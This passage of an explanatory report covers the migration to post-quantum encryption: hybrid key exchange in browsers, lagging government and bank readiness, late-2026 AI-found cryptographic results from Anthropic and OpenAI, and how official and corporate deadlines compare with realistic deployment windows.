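If the server doesn't support the new method, the browser and server use the old one and the page still loads. Google therefore didn't have to wait for every website to support the new method, and Cloudflare could switch its servers without asking its customers to do anything. Using both methods together, known as a hybrid, also made the change less risky. An attacker has to break both, so a flaw in the new method would leave users no worse off than before.

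Cloudflare's figure covers only key establishment. Websites also prove their identity with signed certificates, which are harder to change because the new signatures are larger and the companies that issue certificates have to switch too. The figure also doesn't cover how a website's owner protects data on its internal network.

Governments are further behind. GAO checked 24 US agencies for three basic preparations, and none had fully carried them out. GAO completed the original, restricted version of its report in September 2025, so some agencies have probably made progress since. Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for their most important systems, according to Coker.

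Banks are in between. A bank can protect visits to its website fairly quickly if its network provider has already switched. But it also needs suppliers to update or replace many of its payment terminals, cash machines and the specialised devices that store its keys. Even Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft expect the whole job to take years, and they aim to finish in 2029.

Devices are likely to be the last to switch. Many contain a hardware root of trust, a component that checks whether the device's software is genuine. *Securing the Future*, from the mobile network operators' association GSMA, warns that owners often cannot update this component once the device is in use. A car or electricity meter sold today with the old method may therefore keep that method until the device is scrapped.

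### Why decades of warning were not enough

Defenders have known about the threat since Shor's result in 1994, but not when it would arrive. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that the threat remained largely theoretical for most of the time since. A manager who postponed the work for a year saved money and saw no harm. Data theft strengthens the incentive to delay, because an organisation may not learn for a decade that waiting did harm.

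Most organisations also couldn't finish early, because they had no final standard to install until August 2024. Companies had to wait in a similar way for the technical standards under the EU AI Act. Organisations could still have listed where they used encryption, but many did not. GAO found that agencies lacked expertise in cryptography, a process for making such lists and estimating costs, and plans for testing. Organisations had similar problems with Log4j, which many could not find in their own systems.

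When NIST published its draft timetable in November 2024, the cryptographer Bernstein (2024) replied in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that he had hoped for a "much faster timeline" for retiring elliptic curves. He made an exception for hybrids that combine them with a post-quantum method. NIST's final version kept 2035 as the deadline.

The browser companies had the same warning as federal agencies and got the standard no earlier. They were faster because each could make the change for hundreds of millions of people at once, their software updates itself, and old and new versions could still communicate. A federal agency with thousands of separate systems has none of these advantages for most of its systems. More warning would probably have helped agencies less than an earlier deadline and the money to meet it.

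### The findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model had found. The most important was a new quantum attack on some problems of the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with outside cryptographers, who published their review, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day as Anthropic's results.

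The panel concluded that the attack doesn't threaten the standards at present. The computation it needs grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, where n is the size of each building block in the lattice. This is much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding more blocks. At that size, the new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe, would fall well short of breaking the smallest versions.

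The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether this would make it practical. It advised organisations to continue the transition, since a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also recommended hybrids, the highest security level that each application can support, and systems that let their owners replace a method quickly. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient than structured ones, and some of its results strengthen the case for using them. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

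A separate set of discoveries caused more alarm. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster switch to post-quantum encryption. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported them the same day.

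Some early news reports connected this warning to the lattice results. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two are unrelated. Researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the old methods and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies are not publishing how they found them or exactly when.

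Nobody has officially named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) collects the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack widely used elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warning. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

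If Valsorda is right, some current priorities are wrong. The US government put key establishment before signatures because it expected the attack to come years from now. If an attack worked today, forged signatures could be the more urgent danger, because they would let an attacker impersonate a website or a software supplier immediately. Web connections that already use a hybrid would stay private from anyone who was only listening in, since ML-KEM would still protect the key.

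### Whether any timetable has changed

So far the official dates are the same, and only companies have brought theirs forward:

| What has to change | Deadline before the warning | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | unchanged |
| Most important federal systems | 2030 for key establishment, 2031 for signatures | unchanged |
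| Remaining federal systems | 2035 | unchanged |
| NIST's retirement of the old methods | deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | unchanged, but a faster schedule is coming |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | several years away | first half of 2027 |

NIST plans to publish the faster schedule soon, according to Soghoian. It announced this plan 37 days after issuing the final version of the current schedule. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the June order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but that is true only for the most important systems. Vought's instructions keep the 2035 deadline for the others.

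For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of the old methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). An owner may be able to make that change in the settings. It is unclear whether it would help against the unpublished weaknesses, because only a small group knows what they are.

The open-weight lag matters here, unlike with quantum computers. Suppose the weaknesses are practical to exploit, and an open-weight model can find them seven months after the companies' statement. Anthropic and OpenAI would finish just in time if they keep to their plan. The most important federal systems have until the end of 2030, 49 months after the statement, so they would be exposed for 49 − 7 = 42 months. An 18-month lag would reduce this only to 31 months. This example is pessimistic because officials see no immediate threat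 and an attack could need more computing power than most criminals have.

Defenders would be much worse off if NIST had waited for AI to find a weakness before it began work on new standards. At the pace of the first effort, choosing the methods and writing the standards would have taken until August 2034. Because NIST began this work in response to quantum computers, defenders already have a replacement for the methods that AI has now weakened.

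### The steps that could be finished in time

| Window | Work that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Changing a default in software that updates itself, when the other side can already negotiate | Chrome's move to the final ML-KEM standard in 3 months |
| 7 months | Moving the systems of a well-funded company that controls most of its own technology | Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans, which they have yet to carry out |
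| 18 months | Turning a chosen method into a standard, if a draft exists; listing systems and starting pilots | NIST's final standards, less than 12 months after the drafts; the federal plan for 2026 to 2028 |
| None of these | Choosing a new method, replacing hardware, or moving a whole government | 5 years 7 months to choose; 2030 to 2035 for US agencies |

Changing the default only begins the process in the first row. Coverage on Cloudflare's network took about 20 months to grow from 2% to half, slightly longer than the long window, because other browsers and devices had to follow Chrome. Changing defaults centrally is still the fastest route, and it works best where a few companies control both ends of a connection.

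Organisations can make the next replacement quicker through cryptographic agility, which means building systems that let owners change the encryption method in the settings without rewriting the software. Many systems built this way could switch to an existing standard in weeks. But owners have to build in this agility before they need it, and it cannot help a device whose old method is fixed in a chip.
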